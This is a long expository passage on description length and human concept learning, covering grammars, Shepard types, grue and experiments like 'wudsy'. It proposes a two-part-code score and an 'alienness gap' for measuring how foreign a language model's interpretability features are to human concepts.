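Allowing definitions would not settle the order of the Shepard types either. It would reduce type VI from ten literals to seven, which is still more than type III's four. If XOR is a primitive, type VI needs only three literals, while type III still needs four. A constant difference of four literals between grammars is therefore enough to reverse the order. The constant can be much larger between programming languages, because an interpreter for one written in another usually takes thousands of bits, while the rules being compared may take only dozens.

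The constant has no upper limit. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) describes an ordinary universal computer and a rigged version of it. The rigged computer has a string of a million coin tosses built in, which it prints whenever its program begins with 0. If the program begins with 1, it ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The rigged computer is therefore universal, so the theorem applies to it. The string's complexity is one bit on the rigged computer and almost certainly about a million bits on the ordinary one.

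More data does not always make the constant harmless. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if two computers are fixed in advance and a sequence keeps growing, its complexity per symbol on one approaches its complexity per symbol on the other. If the sequence is fixed first, the choice of computers can make the difference in complexity arbitrarily large. The first guarantee is of little use for a language model's feature. Sampling more text lengthens the string that records where the feature fires, but if one rule covers all of it, the rule stays the same length. Complexity per symbol then falls towards zero on both computers, while the difference in the rule's length between them remains.

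### The search for a neutral language

If one universal language were more natural than the rest, everyone could use it and the constant would not matter. Müller tried to measure naturalness by how easily computers can simulate each other. The rigged computer needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-bit string to simulate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural computers are, in general, the ones that are hard to simulate.

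To make this precise, Müller defined a random walk among universal computers. Once a computer has read the first bit of a program, it may behave from then on like a different computer. The walk follows these changes as random bits are fed in, keeping to paths on which the computer stays universal. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each computer, those shares would measure how natural each one is. The average complexity, weighted by those shares, would not depend on anyone's choice of computer.

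Müller showed that the walk never settles by constructing an endless chain of universal computers in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, which is the chance that a walk starting at the first computer follows the chain forever and never returns.

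Some smaller families of computers do produce a stable result, but someone has to choose the family, and Müller proved that this choice can't be made neutrally either. If all the computers in any family that works shuffle their outputs according to the same computable rule, so that each string stands for a different object, the new family works equally well but gives different complexities. Müller describes this as renaming the objects and argues that every attempt to remove the constants will meet the same difficulty.

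Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that there appears to be no principled way to pick a most natural universal machine, and that choosing one amounts to choosing which patterns to expect before seeing any data. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but eventually accepted that the choice is subjective. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest arguing for a natural encoding instead of a natural machine, but admit that this doesn't solve the problem.

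To measure how alien a feature is, the proposal needs a language that is biased the way people are. A score from a neutral language would reflect how complicated the feature is, without reference to people.

### Grue

Müller's renaming resembles an older argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman (not the Noah Goodman of the concept-learning papers). In 1955 Goodman asked why finding green emeralds is a reason to expect more green emeralds. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds not examined before the date are blue.

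Whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on which words are taken as basic. In English, "grue" means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, so its definition mentions a date. But suppose someone grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. That person would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a date.

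If everything is either green or blue, "grue" is a type II concept, because something is grue if and only if it is green and was examined before a set time, or is blue and was not. Without an XOR operator, "green" takes one literal to define and "grue" takes four. In a vocabulary with "grue" as a basic term instead of "green", these counts are reversed, even though the operators are the same.

Changing the vocabulary can have a larger effect on the Shepard types, swapping the simplest and the most complex. One such change replaces "red" with a new basic property, "even", which applies to an object that has none or exactly two of the properties red, square and large. Anyone who knows whether an object is even, square and large can work out its colour, so the new vocabulary still tells all eight objects apart. Type VI, the hardest concept for people, now takes one literal, while "blue", the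 easiest, takes ten because it depends on the parity of all three properties in the new vocabulary.

When Carcassi and Szymanik compared 358 grammars, they changed the operators and kept the properties fixed. They reasoned that languages with different properties could not describe the same objects, so their description lengths could not be compared. But the "even" vocabulary does describe the same objects with different properties. A network trained on the board game Othello learned a vocabulary of this kind, representing pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

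In the 1980s, David Lewis gave the best-known reply to arguments like Goodman's. He held that some properties are natural, meaning that things which share them really are alike, whatever language anyone speaks. A few, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural. Others are natural to the extent that they have short definitions in terms of those few. On this view "green" is a better predicate than "grue" because it picks out a more natural property, and simplicity should be measured in a vocabulary of natural properties. Lewis also pointed out that without this restriction, any theory can be made to look simple, by the same trick that Müller's rigged computer uses. However complicated the theory is, someone can invent a predicate that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then shrinks to one short sentence, which says that the predicate applies to everything.

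Even if Lewis is right, natural properties are a poor vocabulary for scoring features. A definition of "sarcastic" or "Arabic script" in terms of mass and charge would be enormous, if anyone could write it, yet people use both concepts easily. Lengths in that vocabulary would measure how far a concept is from physics. Goodman's own solution suits the purpose better. He held that "green" is preferable because people have a long record of using it in successful predictions, which he called entrenchment. Philosophers have objected that this makes good reasoning depend on the history of a language, but that dependence is an advantage when measuring distance from human concepts.

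### Where bias enters

A grammar can favour some concepts over others through its vocabulary, its operators, its restrictions on the form of expressions, and the weights it gives its symbols. A change of vocabulary can reduce any concept to a single literal. Replacing one complete set of two-input operators with another changes lengths at most polynomially, but restrictions on form can change them exponentially. Goodman and colleagues, for example, had their model learners build rules in disjunctive normal form. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that this restriction, which can look like a technical convenience, amounts to a psychological hypothesis about the form in which people represent concepts.

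Each property and operator in a grammar adds a set amount to a description's length. Counting literals sets this amount at zero for every operator. When length is measured in bits, a description of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so the learner expects a three-bit symbol an eighth of the time. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter concludes from this that something is simple only relative to a way of measuring length, just as it is probable only relative to a probability distribution.

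Whether a grammar contains XOR also becomes a matter of degree if operators can add to a description's length. Suppose each use of XOR or "if and only if" adds as much length as one and a half literals, while "and", "or" and "not" still add none.

| Price of XOR | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 literals | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
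| Not available | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

With this length assigned to XOR, types III, IV and V fall between II and VI, as they do for human adults in the standard experiments. Any length between one and two literals has the same effect. If XOR adds no length, type VI is too easy, and if XOR isn't available, type II ties with type III. This is weak evidence that people have an XOR that adds length, because there are only six types and the length was free to vary. The match also holds only for the standard order. In the general order, type II is harder than type IV, and no length for XOR can produce that, because type II's description is never longer than four literals and type IV's is never shorter than five.

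## Experiments on people: which grammar do they use?

In the previous section, the length assigned to XOR came from adjusting one number until six concepts were in the right order. With many more concepts and learners, researchers can adjust the lengths of every property and operator in a grammar at once. They assume that people favour rules that are short in whatever grammar they use. Learners with different grammars would then make different mistakes, so people's actual mistakes are evidence about their grammar.

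### From a rule's probability to its length

Much of this work starts from the model of a learner that Goodman and colleagues published in 2008. The learner sees objects labelled as members or non-members and considers rules that could explain the labels. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a rule F after seeing the labelled examples E is

P(F | E) ∝ P(F) × P(E | F)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(F), the prior, is the probability of the rule before the learner sees any examples. P(E | F), the likelihood, measures how well the rule accounts for the labels.

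The grammar supplies the prior. A learner builds a rule by making a series of choices, and the prior is the product of their probabilities. Suppose objects have a colour, a shape, a size and a shading, each with two possible values, and every rule is a list of clauses joined by "or". These are the choices behind the rule "blue":

| Choice | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start a clause | 1/2 | 1 |
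| Add no more clauses | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Put a property in the clause | 1/2 | 1 |
| Add no more properties | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Pick colour from the four properties | 1/4 | 2 |
| Pick blue instead of red | 1/2 | 1 |

The probabilities multiply to 1/288. The last column gives minus the base-2 logarithm of each one, and these add up to about 8.2. This is the link between bits and probability from the previous section, applied to a whole rule:

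description length in bits = −log₂ P(F)

The thirds appear because the learner doesn't know in advance how common each choice is. Goodman and colleagues treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which makes an option more probable each time the rule uses it:

probability of an option = (times used so far + 1) ÷ (choices of this kind so far + number of options)

After a learner has started one clause, the probability of stopping is (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 1/3.

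This formula gives shorter descriptions to rules that mention the same property more than once. "(Blue and small) or (circle and plain)" takes 24.0 bits, while "(blue and small) or (blue and plain)" takes 22.6 because it mentions colour twice, even though both rules have the same number of literals as written. People also seem to favour rules that reuse a property. In a later experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, participants learned "blue or green" more easily than "circle or blue".

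The likelihood allows for exceptions. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where b is a number that the researcher sets. In bits, each error costs 1.44b, so the most probable rule is the one with the smallest total of

bits for the rule + 1.44b × number of errors

This is a kind of two-part code. Goodman and colleagues apply it to a well-known set of nine examples from 1978. With the properties named as above, "blue" classifies seven of the nine correctly, and the 24-bit rule classifies all of them correctly. The 24-bit rule is 15.8 bits longer but avoids two errors, so it gives the shorter total description once b is above about 5.5. In Goodman and colleagues' simulations, rules with one property rank highest when b is 1, and the 24-bit rule ranks highest when b is 6.

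Showing the learner the whole set of examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, so the model predicts that people begin with short, rough rules and move to longer, exact ones as they practise. Data from 1993 fit this prediction. After one round of training, people relied mainly on single properties that gave the right answer most of the time. By the end, they used a more complicated rule that was always right. The model accounts for 69% of the variation in their early answers with b set to 1, and 95% of the variation in their final answers with b set to 7.

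When b is 3, the model predicts error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for Shepard types I to VI, which matches the standard order. When b is 1, type II becomes harder than types III, IV and V, as it was for people who classified colour patches. Goodman and colleagues do not know whether this match is a coincidence.

Researchers had chosen most of the concepts in these tests by hand, which could favour one theory over another. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with random concepts. They showed 47 students amoebas that varied in seven properties. For each concept, a student saw three to six members and two non-members, then classified all 128 possible amoebas without being told the right answers. With its settings fixed in advance, the model gave the students' answers a typical probability of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the runs where answers were consistent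 enough to identify a rule, most students seemed to use only one or two of the seven.

### The meaning of "wudsy"

Goodman and colleagues used only one grammar and did not claim it was the right one. To compare several, Piantadosi and colleagues recruited 1,596 people online and asked them to work out the meaning of "wudsy", supposedly a word in an alien language. Participants saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, which were squares, circles and triangles in three colours and three sizes. For each set, they guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the correct answers, which stayed on the screen. Across participants the word had 108 meanings, from "circle" to "same shape as a blue object". Each meaning had two fixed sequences of sets, and about 20 people learned it from each sequence.

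For each candidate grammar, the researchers fitted a model learner to people's answers on one of the two sequences by adjusting the probability of every property and operator, how quickly the learner forgot earlier examples, and how often it guessed. They then used the fitted model to predict people's answers on the other sequence. The model's mistakes matter as much as its correct answers. For example, a learner whose grammar favours short rules will try "circle" before "circle and not blue", so it will wrongly accept blue circles at first.

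The score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to people's answers, so a score closer to zero is better. The table covers only the meanings that "and", "or" and "not" can express.

| Grammar or model | Score on held-out answers | R² for single answers | R² for average accuracy on each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Boolean: "and", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
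| "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | −16,305 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Disjunctive normal form | −16,344 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| "And", "or", "not" | −16,427 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "Not both" (NAND) only | −16,816 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Full Boolean with no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Exemplar model | −23,634 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Removing the preference for short rules worsens the fit far more than changing the operators does. Without that preference, the best-fitting grammar explains almost none of the variation in how hard the concepts are. This is better evidence for description length than Feldman's correlation, because the grammars with and without the preference are otherwise identical.

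The exemplar model did badly, but it was not the strongest possible rival. Piantadosi and colleagues had to invent a measure of similarity between whole sets of shapes. Their model also kept each property's weight the same for every concept, so it could not shift attention to the relevant properties, as ALCOVE does to account for the ease of type II.

The top two grammars differ by 8 points, which means that the first made the held-out answers about 4,000 times as probable. But the score adds up small differences over a great many answers, and a different choice of concepts could have changed the gap. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the full Boolean grammar and the next three in the table, including the one with only "and", "or" and "not". The order of the leading grammars also changed when the researchers repeated the fitting. The data are evidence against a grammar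 built only from "not both", but they don't settle whether people have "if and only if" as a primitive, which matters for comparing people with networks.

The grammar with only "and", "or" and "not" comes fourth in the table, but the last column shows that it predicts the average difficulty of a concept better than the top-ranked grammar does, with an R² of 0.70 against 0.60. The score depends on which mistakes people make and when, while average accuracy depends only on how many they make. Researchers therefore have some reason to use the smaller grammar to estimate how hard people would find a feature, and the larger one to predict what rule people would guess after a few examples. Neither reason is strong, because Piantadosi and colleagues did not test whether the gap between 0.70 and 0.60 is reliable.

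The fitting also determines how many bits each symbol takes. In the full Boolean grammar, "implies" has a probability of about 0.001, or roughly 10 bits, while "if and only if" takes far fewer. "Circle" is about twice as probable as "square" or "triangle", so it takes one bit fewer. Piantadosi and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards circles, but it may reflect the concepts they chose instead of how people think. Far more of those concepts mention circles than squares or triangles, and they varied which real shape played the part of the circle from one participant to the next. Any grammar of text would have the same problem, because fitting it to concepts about, say, programming could assign too few bits to programming terms.

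Both sequences taught the same 108 meanings, so the held-out score tests a grammar on new examples of familiar concepts. Scoring a language model's features would mean applying the grammar to concepts it was not fitted to. The experiment with random amoebas is closer to that, and its predictions were better than guessing but far from exact.

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) rejects the whole approach. It argues that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn, and that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when these are also easier to process. The fall in R² from 0.60 to 0.06 is hard to reconcile with the first claim, at least for rules about shapes. The second claim is harder to dismiss. When researchers use people's behaviour to fit how much each operator adds to a rule's length, operators that are hard to process will add more, so length partly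 measures processing effort. This may not matter for measuring distance from human concepts, since the aim is to predict what people find difficult, whatever the cause.

### Some, all and how many

"And", "or" and "not" cannot express a meaning such as "the only blue one", because whether a shape fits depends on the other shapes in the set. Expressing it requires a quantifier, such as "there is some object" or "for all objects". These are first-order quantifiers, which range over objects. Second-order quantifiers range over properties, as in "there is some colour that all the objects share".

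Piantadosi and colleagues tested 16 grammars that added different combinations of quantifiers to the full Boolean one, this time on all 108 meanings. The best added "some", "all" and "at most one", and scored −79,023, against −81,845 for the full Boolean grammar alone. It was reliably better than each of the other 15. Adding second-order quantifiers lowered the score in every combination, but the version tested was simple and covered only the shapes, colours and sizes in the experiment.

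The evidence for first-order quantifiers comes from relatively few concepts. People quickly learned "there is another object of the same colour", which a grammar without quantifiers cannot express. But they never seemed to master most of the concepts that need a quantifier, and their answers often fitted a simpler rule that was nearly right. As for second-order quantifiers, people can understand a sentence about a shared colour. The researchers stress that they tested what people naturally learn from examples, not what they can think.

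Kemp, in *Quantification and the language of thought* (2009), reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with 20 adults. Half of them saw cards with one square, which could have any combination of a border, dots and a slash. The other half saw cards with three squares, where the first could have a border, the second dots and the third a slash. Both groups had eight possible cards, and a concept's formula in "and", "or" and "not" is equally long for both. But if a grammar can quantify over objects and not over properties, some concepts have a much shorter description when there are three squares.

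Type VI is the clearest case. One version contains the cards with either one mark or all three. For a single square, its shortest formula has ten literals. With three squares, it can be written as "exactly one or all of the squares have their mark", which has length 4 in Kemp's grammar. The length of "at least two squares have their mark", a version of type IV, drops from 5 to 2. These two concepts differed most in relative difficulty between the groups, and both were easier with three squares.

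| Grammar | Correlation with learning time, one square | Correlation with learning time, three squares |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not" | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Adds quantifiers over objects | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Adds quantifiers over objects and properties | 0.26 | 0.83 |

When participants described the two concepts in words, 18 of the 20 descriptions from the group with three squares mentioned counting or quantity, compared with 3 of 20 from the other group. So the hardest of the Shepard types gets easier when people see the same information as separate things they can count. A passage of text can likewise be treated as one object with many properties or as a row of separate tokens, and a feature's description length may depend on which of these the grammar assumes.

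Kemp also considered a grammar that could state directly that two properties have the same value, a form of "if and only if". This grammar made type II simpler than every type except type I, but neither group's learning times matched that order. This seems to conflict with the grammar that fit best in the "wudsy" experiment. The conflict largely disappears if people have the operator but using it adds substantial length to a description, as the earlier calculation for the Shepard types suggested. The operator added almost no length in Kemp's grammar, whereas the "wudsy" analysis estimated the added length from the data.

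### Grammars for other subjects

Description length also predicts learning for material other than shapes with marks on them. In *Learning and using relational theories*, Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum applied the same idea to systems of relations, and found in two experiments that it explained people's learning and reasoning better than a rival approach. In *Exploring the conceptual universe*, Kemp (2012) set out a general scheme for describing domains, such as family relationships or geometric figures, in terms of objects, properties and relations. According to Piantadosi and colleagues, description length closely fitted people's behaviour across 11 of these domains.

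A new subject usually needs a new set of basic operations, which researchers tend to choose by intuition. Romano, Salles and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought*, proposed a way to check that choice. They started with Geo, a grammar that describes sequences of points on an octagon using steps, reflections and repetitions, and added 11 operations that no one would expect people to use, such as moving to the point given by a digit of π. They then fitted the probability of every operation to data from 23 French adults, who had watched the start of each sequence and predicted the rest. The added operations were much less probable than the original ones, so a researcher could safely remove them.

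The test was easy because the original experiment used sequences chosen to be short in Geo, which favored Geo's operations. The method can also reject only operations that someone has thought to include, so it cannot reveal that an important one is missing. Still, it would take little effort to use it as a check on a grammar for text. If the data did not rule out plainly absurd operations, there would be little reason to trust the code lengths of the sensible ones.

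The formula for bits doesn't account for the many descriptions a sequence can have. In Romano and colleagues' expanded grammar, a sequence has more than half a million descriptions on average, and its total probability is the sum of their probabilities. The researchers found that this total was related to the length of the shortest description roughly as theory predicts for universal languages. At least for this grammar, then, the shortest description is a reasonable substitute for the full set.

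In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues propose that people have several languages of thought, for domains such as mathematics, music and shape, each with its own small set of symbols. If they are right, description lengths fitted to coloured shapes should not be used for text. None of the grammars described here covers text.

### Whose grammar?

A grammar fitted to averages may not describe any one person. The average learning curve in the "wudsy" experiment rises gradually, but Piantadosi and colleagues point out that individuals often seem to grasp a rule suddenly and then make almost no more errors. The curve is smooth because they do this at different times.

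Vocabulary also varies from group to group. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) notes that cultures differ in which concepts they have words for, and that some communities have their own jargon. The same concept can therefore have a short description for programmers and a long one for everyone else. Operators may vary less. Researchers have used Geo to model how French adults, preschool children and adults from an indigenous Amazonian group continue sequences, which suggests that some of its symbols are widely shared.

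A person's grammar can also change within half an hour. In *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018) taught 44 adults a series of concepts, using objects with four coloured lights that could be on or off. One group practised on three concepts that have short descriptions only in a grammar with XOR, such as "green or blue but not both". The other group practised on concepts that use ordinary "or". Both groups then learned the same two new concepts, with the colours reassigned each time.

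| New concept | Length without XOR | Length with XOR | Time after XOR practice | Time after ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and (q XOR r) | 9 | 5 | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| p and (q or r) | 5 | 5 | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

Description lengths count operators as well as properties. In a session of about 21 minutes, practice with XOR nearly halved the time people needed for a new concept that used it. It also nearly doubled the time for the ordinary concept, so the practice had not simply made people better at the task. A probabilistic grammar predicts this trade-off. The probabilities of the operators must add up to 1, so if XOR becomes more probable, and therefore shorter, other operators have to become longer.

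Tano and colleagues conclude that people turn expressions they use often into new symbols, which makes the language of thought difficult to determine by experiment. The final concepts came straight after the practice, so the results could also reflect a temporary expectation that the next rule would resemble the last few. Either way, the length of a concept depends on what a person has recently been doing. Some features may have much shorter descriptions for an interpretability researcher who has spent months reading features than for a newcomer, and a grammar fitted to newcomers would not capture this difference.

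## Theory: a description-length score for a language model's features

Researchers have fitted grammars to people for coloured shapes, but not for text. Most of a scoring method doesn't depend on which grammar it uses, though, so it is possible to work out the method before anyone has the right grammar. It has six steps:

1. Sample a fixed number of contexts, each consisting of a token and the text before it.
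2. Set a threshold for the feature's activity.
3. Record the firing set.
4. Search the grammar for a rule that picks out nearly the same contexts.
5. Find the length of the rule in bits.
6. Find how many more bits it takes to list the exceptions.

The score is the total of the last two steps:

description length = bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions

Description length can't be measured in literals here, because a list of exceptions doesn't contain any. The choice of unit can affect the result. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) distinguishes parsimony, length in bits and Kolmogorov complexity, and notes that they may rank explanations differently.

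### A worked example

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) explains a two-part code as a message from one person to another. Both have the same table of objects, but only the sender knows each object's class. The sender wants to communicate the classes in as few bits as possible. For a feature, the objects are the sampled contexts and the classes are "fires" and "doesn't fire".

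Suppose a feature fires on 40 of 1,000 contexts. There are about 2²³⁸ ways to choose 40 contexts from 1,000, so identifying them directly takes 238 bits. Suppose also that the grammar contains a 30-bit rule that agrees with the feature on all but five contexts. There are about 2⁴³ ways to choose five contexts from 1,000, so identifying the exceptions takes another 43 bits. The receiver applies the rule and then reverses its answer for those five.

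| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the firing set | 0 | 238 | 238 |
| Rule with five exceptions | 30 | 43 | 73 |

The receiver also has to know how long the list is. Quinlan and Rivest's method would add about 10 bits for this to each total, so the rule still saves 165 bits.

The shortest description often leaves some exceptions in place. In this example, extending the rule to cover one more exception shortens the description only if the extension takes fewer than 7.6 bits. Quinlan and Rivest give an extreme case, a table of 14 Saturday mornings, some suitable for an unnamed activity. A list of the suitable mornings takes 14.9 bits. A decision tree that classifies every morning correctly takes 18.2 bits, plus 5.6 bits to convey that it has no exceptions, for a total of 23.8, so the list is shorter.

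The right number of bits to add for an exception depends on whom the score represents. The five exceptions add 8.6 bits each. That corresponds to setting b to about 6 in Goodman and colleagues' model of a human learner, close to the value of 7 that fitted people's answers at the end of training. Beginners' answers fitted a value of 1, which adds only 1.4 bits per exception. A score for beginners would therefore favour much rougher rules than a score for experts.

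The score also depends on the sample size. With 10,000 contexts and the same error rate, the rule would still take 30 bits, but its 50 exceptions would take about 450. Scores are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size, and researchers should report the bits for the rule and for the exceptions separately. A rare feature that fires in only two of 1,000 contexts can't get a high score, however strange it is, because listing those two contexts takes only 19 bits. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain about one Arabic token.

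One solution is to sample 500 contexts where the feature fires and 500 where it doesn't, which gives every feature the same maximum of about 995 bits. The contexts where it doesn't fire should include near misses. For a feature that fires on Arabic, if those contexts were all ordinary English, the description "not English" would separate the two sets perfectly.

Finding the shortest rule is intractable in general, so a search gives only an upper limit on the description length. Some sets look random even though they have short rules. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the example of the digits of π, which seem to have no structure although a short program can compute them.

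### Two-part codes and human learners

Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested whether a two-part code predicts which categories people find hard to learn. Fourteen people played a video game in which they told enemy spaceships from allied ones by the height of a "tube" and the radius of a "pod". These two measurements were the axes of a square grid of 16 cells. Each category consisted of four cells, and each person learned 12 categories, playing for five minutes on each.

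The grammar describes a category using up to four rectangles. There are ten sizes of rectangle, each with a probability of 1/10, and every position for a given size is equally likely. A 2 × 2 block fits into the grid in nine positions, so each placement has a probability of 1/90 and takes 6.5 bits to describe. Two separate 1 × 2 strips take 7.9 bits each, or 15.8 together. Four scattered cells take 29.3 bits when described one at a time.

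For most of the 12 categories, the shortest description gives a rectangle larger than the category and then specifies which cells inside it are members. The lengths range from 6.3 to 26.9 bits.

Players did worse on categories with longer descriptions, and length accounted for 38% of the variation in 168 individual scores. This is much more than the 6% and 11% that Aitkin and Feldman found, also using individual scores. The code predicted single answers less well, and the correlation between its predictions and people's decisions ranged from 0.05 to 0.51 across the 12 categories.

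Fass and Feldman assumed that all ten sizes were equally likely, rather than fitting the description length of each rectangle to people's answers. They acknowledged that the choice of language strongly affects the result. Their experiment is evidence that a two-part code can predict difficulty even with a hand-chosen grammar, and the fitted grammars of the previous section are evidence that the lengths can come from human data. A score for text would need both a two-part code that predicts difficulty and lengths that come from human data.

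### Measuring foreignness as well as complexity

A feature can have a long description without being alien. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean takes a long rule to describe, but each part of the rule is familiar. A feature that fired at random would have an even longer description, but there would be nothing foreign to understand.

One way to separate complexity from foreignness is to describe the same firing set in two grammars, one fitted to people and one fitted to the network, and subtract:

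alienness gap = description length in the human grammar − description length in the network grammar

The name and definition of the gap do not come from the literature, and nobody has computed it for a real feature. Both grammars should encode the exceptions with the same code, so that any difference comes from the rules and how well they fit.

Suppose two features each take 200 bits to describe in the human grammar. If the network grammar describes one in 60 bits and the other in 190, their gaps are 140 and 10. Judged only by their length in the human grammar, they would look equally alien, but the second is just complicated, because its description is long in both grammars. The table gives an example of each combination.

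| | Short in the network grammar | Long in the network grammar |
|---|---|---|
| **Short in the human grammar** | A shared concept, such as Arabic script. The gap is near zero. | A human concept that the network has to piece together, such as "words with a double letter" for a network that reads most words as single tokens. The gap is negative. |
| **Long in the human grammar** | A candidate for an alien feature, such as the first token of a split Arabic letter, if the human grammar has no term for tokens. The gap is large. | A feature that is complicated in any terms, such as one that mixes several unrelated kinds of text. The gap is near zero. |

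Since bits correspond to probabilities, the gap also shows how much more probable the description is under one grammar than under the other. A gap of 10 bits means that the description is about a thousand times as probable under the network grammar as under the human grammar.

It is hard to decide what the network's vocabulary is. If every feature in a dictionary of 4,096 counts as a basic property, and all are equally likely, then each takes 12 bits. The gap would then be the human length minus 12, which adds no information to the human length itself. A researcher could avoid this by using only features from earlier layers as the vocabulary, or by fitting the grammar to the concepts that the network learns most easily from examples. These two methods could give different gaps for the same feature.

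The gap also has an upper limit if the human grammar allows definitions and can define everything in the network's grammar. By the argument behind the invariance theorem, the gap can't exceed the length of those definitions plus a small amount for using them. A large gap may therefore reflect a few missing terms. Suppose 50 features all depend on one property that takes 60 bits to express in human terms. Scored separately, the features would need 3,000 bits for that property. If it were defined once, and each feature's rule used 10 bits to refer to the definition, the total would be 560 bits. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts, and scoring features together would show which words save the most bits.

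They also expect that concepts humans and machines seem to share, such as sentiment, will turn out to differ on inspection. In a two-part code, such a concept would appear as a short rule with a long list of exceptions.

### Earlier proposals

The closest published measure is the novelty score in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues measured the error in reconstructing each concept from a set of directions derived from human games, then subtracted the error in reconstructing it from directions derived from AlphaZero's games. The alienness gap has the same form, but it compares the lengths of rules instead of reconstruction errors. Its human side would also come from experiments on how people learn rather than from records of how they play.

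*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) comes close to measuring the human half of the gap. It estimates the description length of a network's representation by assuming that the representation has a symbolic structure, as many theorists believe conscious human thought does. A representation without that structure gets a high score, even if a shorter description exists in some other form. Because the method assumes only one form, a high score could be due to either foreignness or complexity.

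Another approach is to test how well each layer of a network encodes human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. This is evidence that the deeper layers rely on something else, but it doesn't measure how hard that would be to describe.

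Two philosophical papers raise the question but don't propose a score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for a formal theory of "explanatory complexity classes", which would group minds by what they can explain to one another, but they leave the definition to later work. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that have stable effects on the network while the labels people give them keep changing. Unstable labels are a useful sign that a feature may be alien, but a poor vocabulary could also cause them.

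### A vocabulary for text

The amoebas in Feldman's experiment varied in four properties because the experimenter drew them that way, but nobody has an equivalent list of properties for text. At least four kinds of vocabulary could be used to describe a model's features, and each makes different features look simple.

| Vocabulary | Example of a basic term | Short descriptions for | Long descriptions for |
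|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | the token "March" | exact strings | meanings and topics |
| Word classes | plural noun | grammatical patterns | subject matter |
| Lexical database | "month" | things that people have sorted into kinds | punctuation, code, tone |
| English phrases, with lengths from a language model | "legal disclaimers" | things that people often write about | patterns without a usual name |

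GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens, so naming one takes 15.6 bits if all are equally likely. A feature that fires on the names of the months would need twelve tokens, or about 187 bits. In a lexical database, a catalogue of word meanings arranged by kind, "month" is a single entry, which takes about 17 bits to name if the database has 100,000 entries. A feature for a closing bracket followed by a semicolon is short to describe in tokens but missing from the database. Tokens also come from the model's own tokenizer, so a human grammar built on them would make the model's features seem less alien than they are.

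Combining vocabularies helps shorten descriptions, and Boggust and colleagues' semantic regexes mix exact strings with fields of meaning. But each added term lengthens the codes for the others. If all terms are equally likely, doubling the vocabulary adds one bit to each use of a term.

English phrases cover the widest range, and a language model can supply their lengths. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the formula, in which the length of a text is the sum over its tokens of

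−log₂ (probability of the token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

A phrase of three tokens with probabilities of 1/100, 1/4 and 1/2 takes 6.6 + 2 + 1 = 9.6 bits. The result depends on the model, its tokenizer and the prompt, so researchers have to fix all three in advance. More seriously, these lengths reflect how often people write a phrase, not how easily they learn the concept. Because the lengths come from a network, they could also make the human grammar resemble the network's.

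The lengths can be based on people instead. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes rules in English, and a Bayesian model weighs them using a prior estimated from human judgments. The combined system predicted people's answers in two concept-learning experiments involving numbers and sets. Nobody seems to have tried this method on categories of text, but it is the most promising starting point for a human grammar of this kind.

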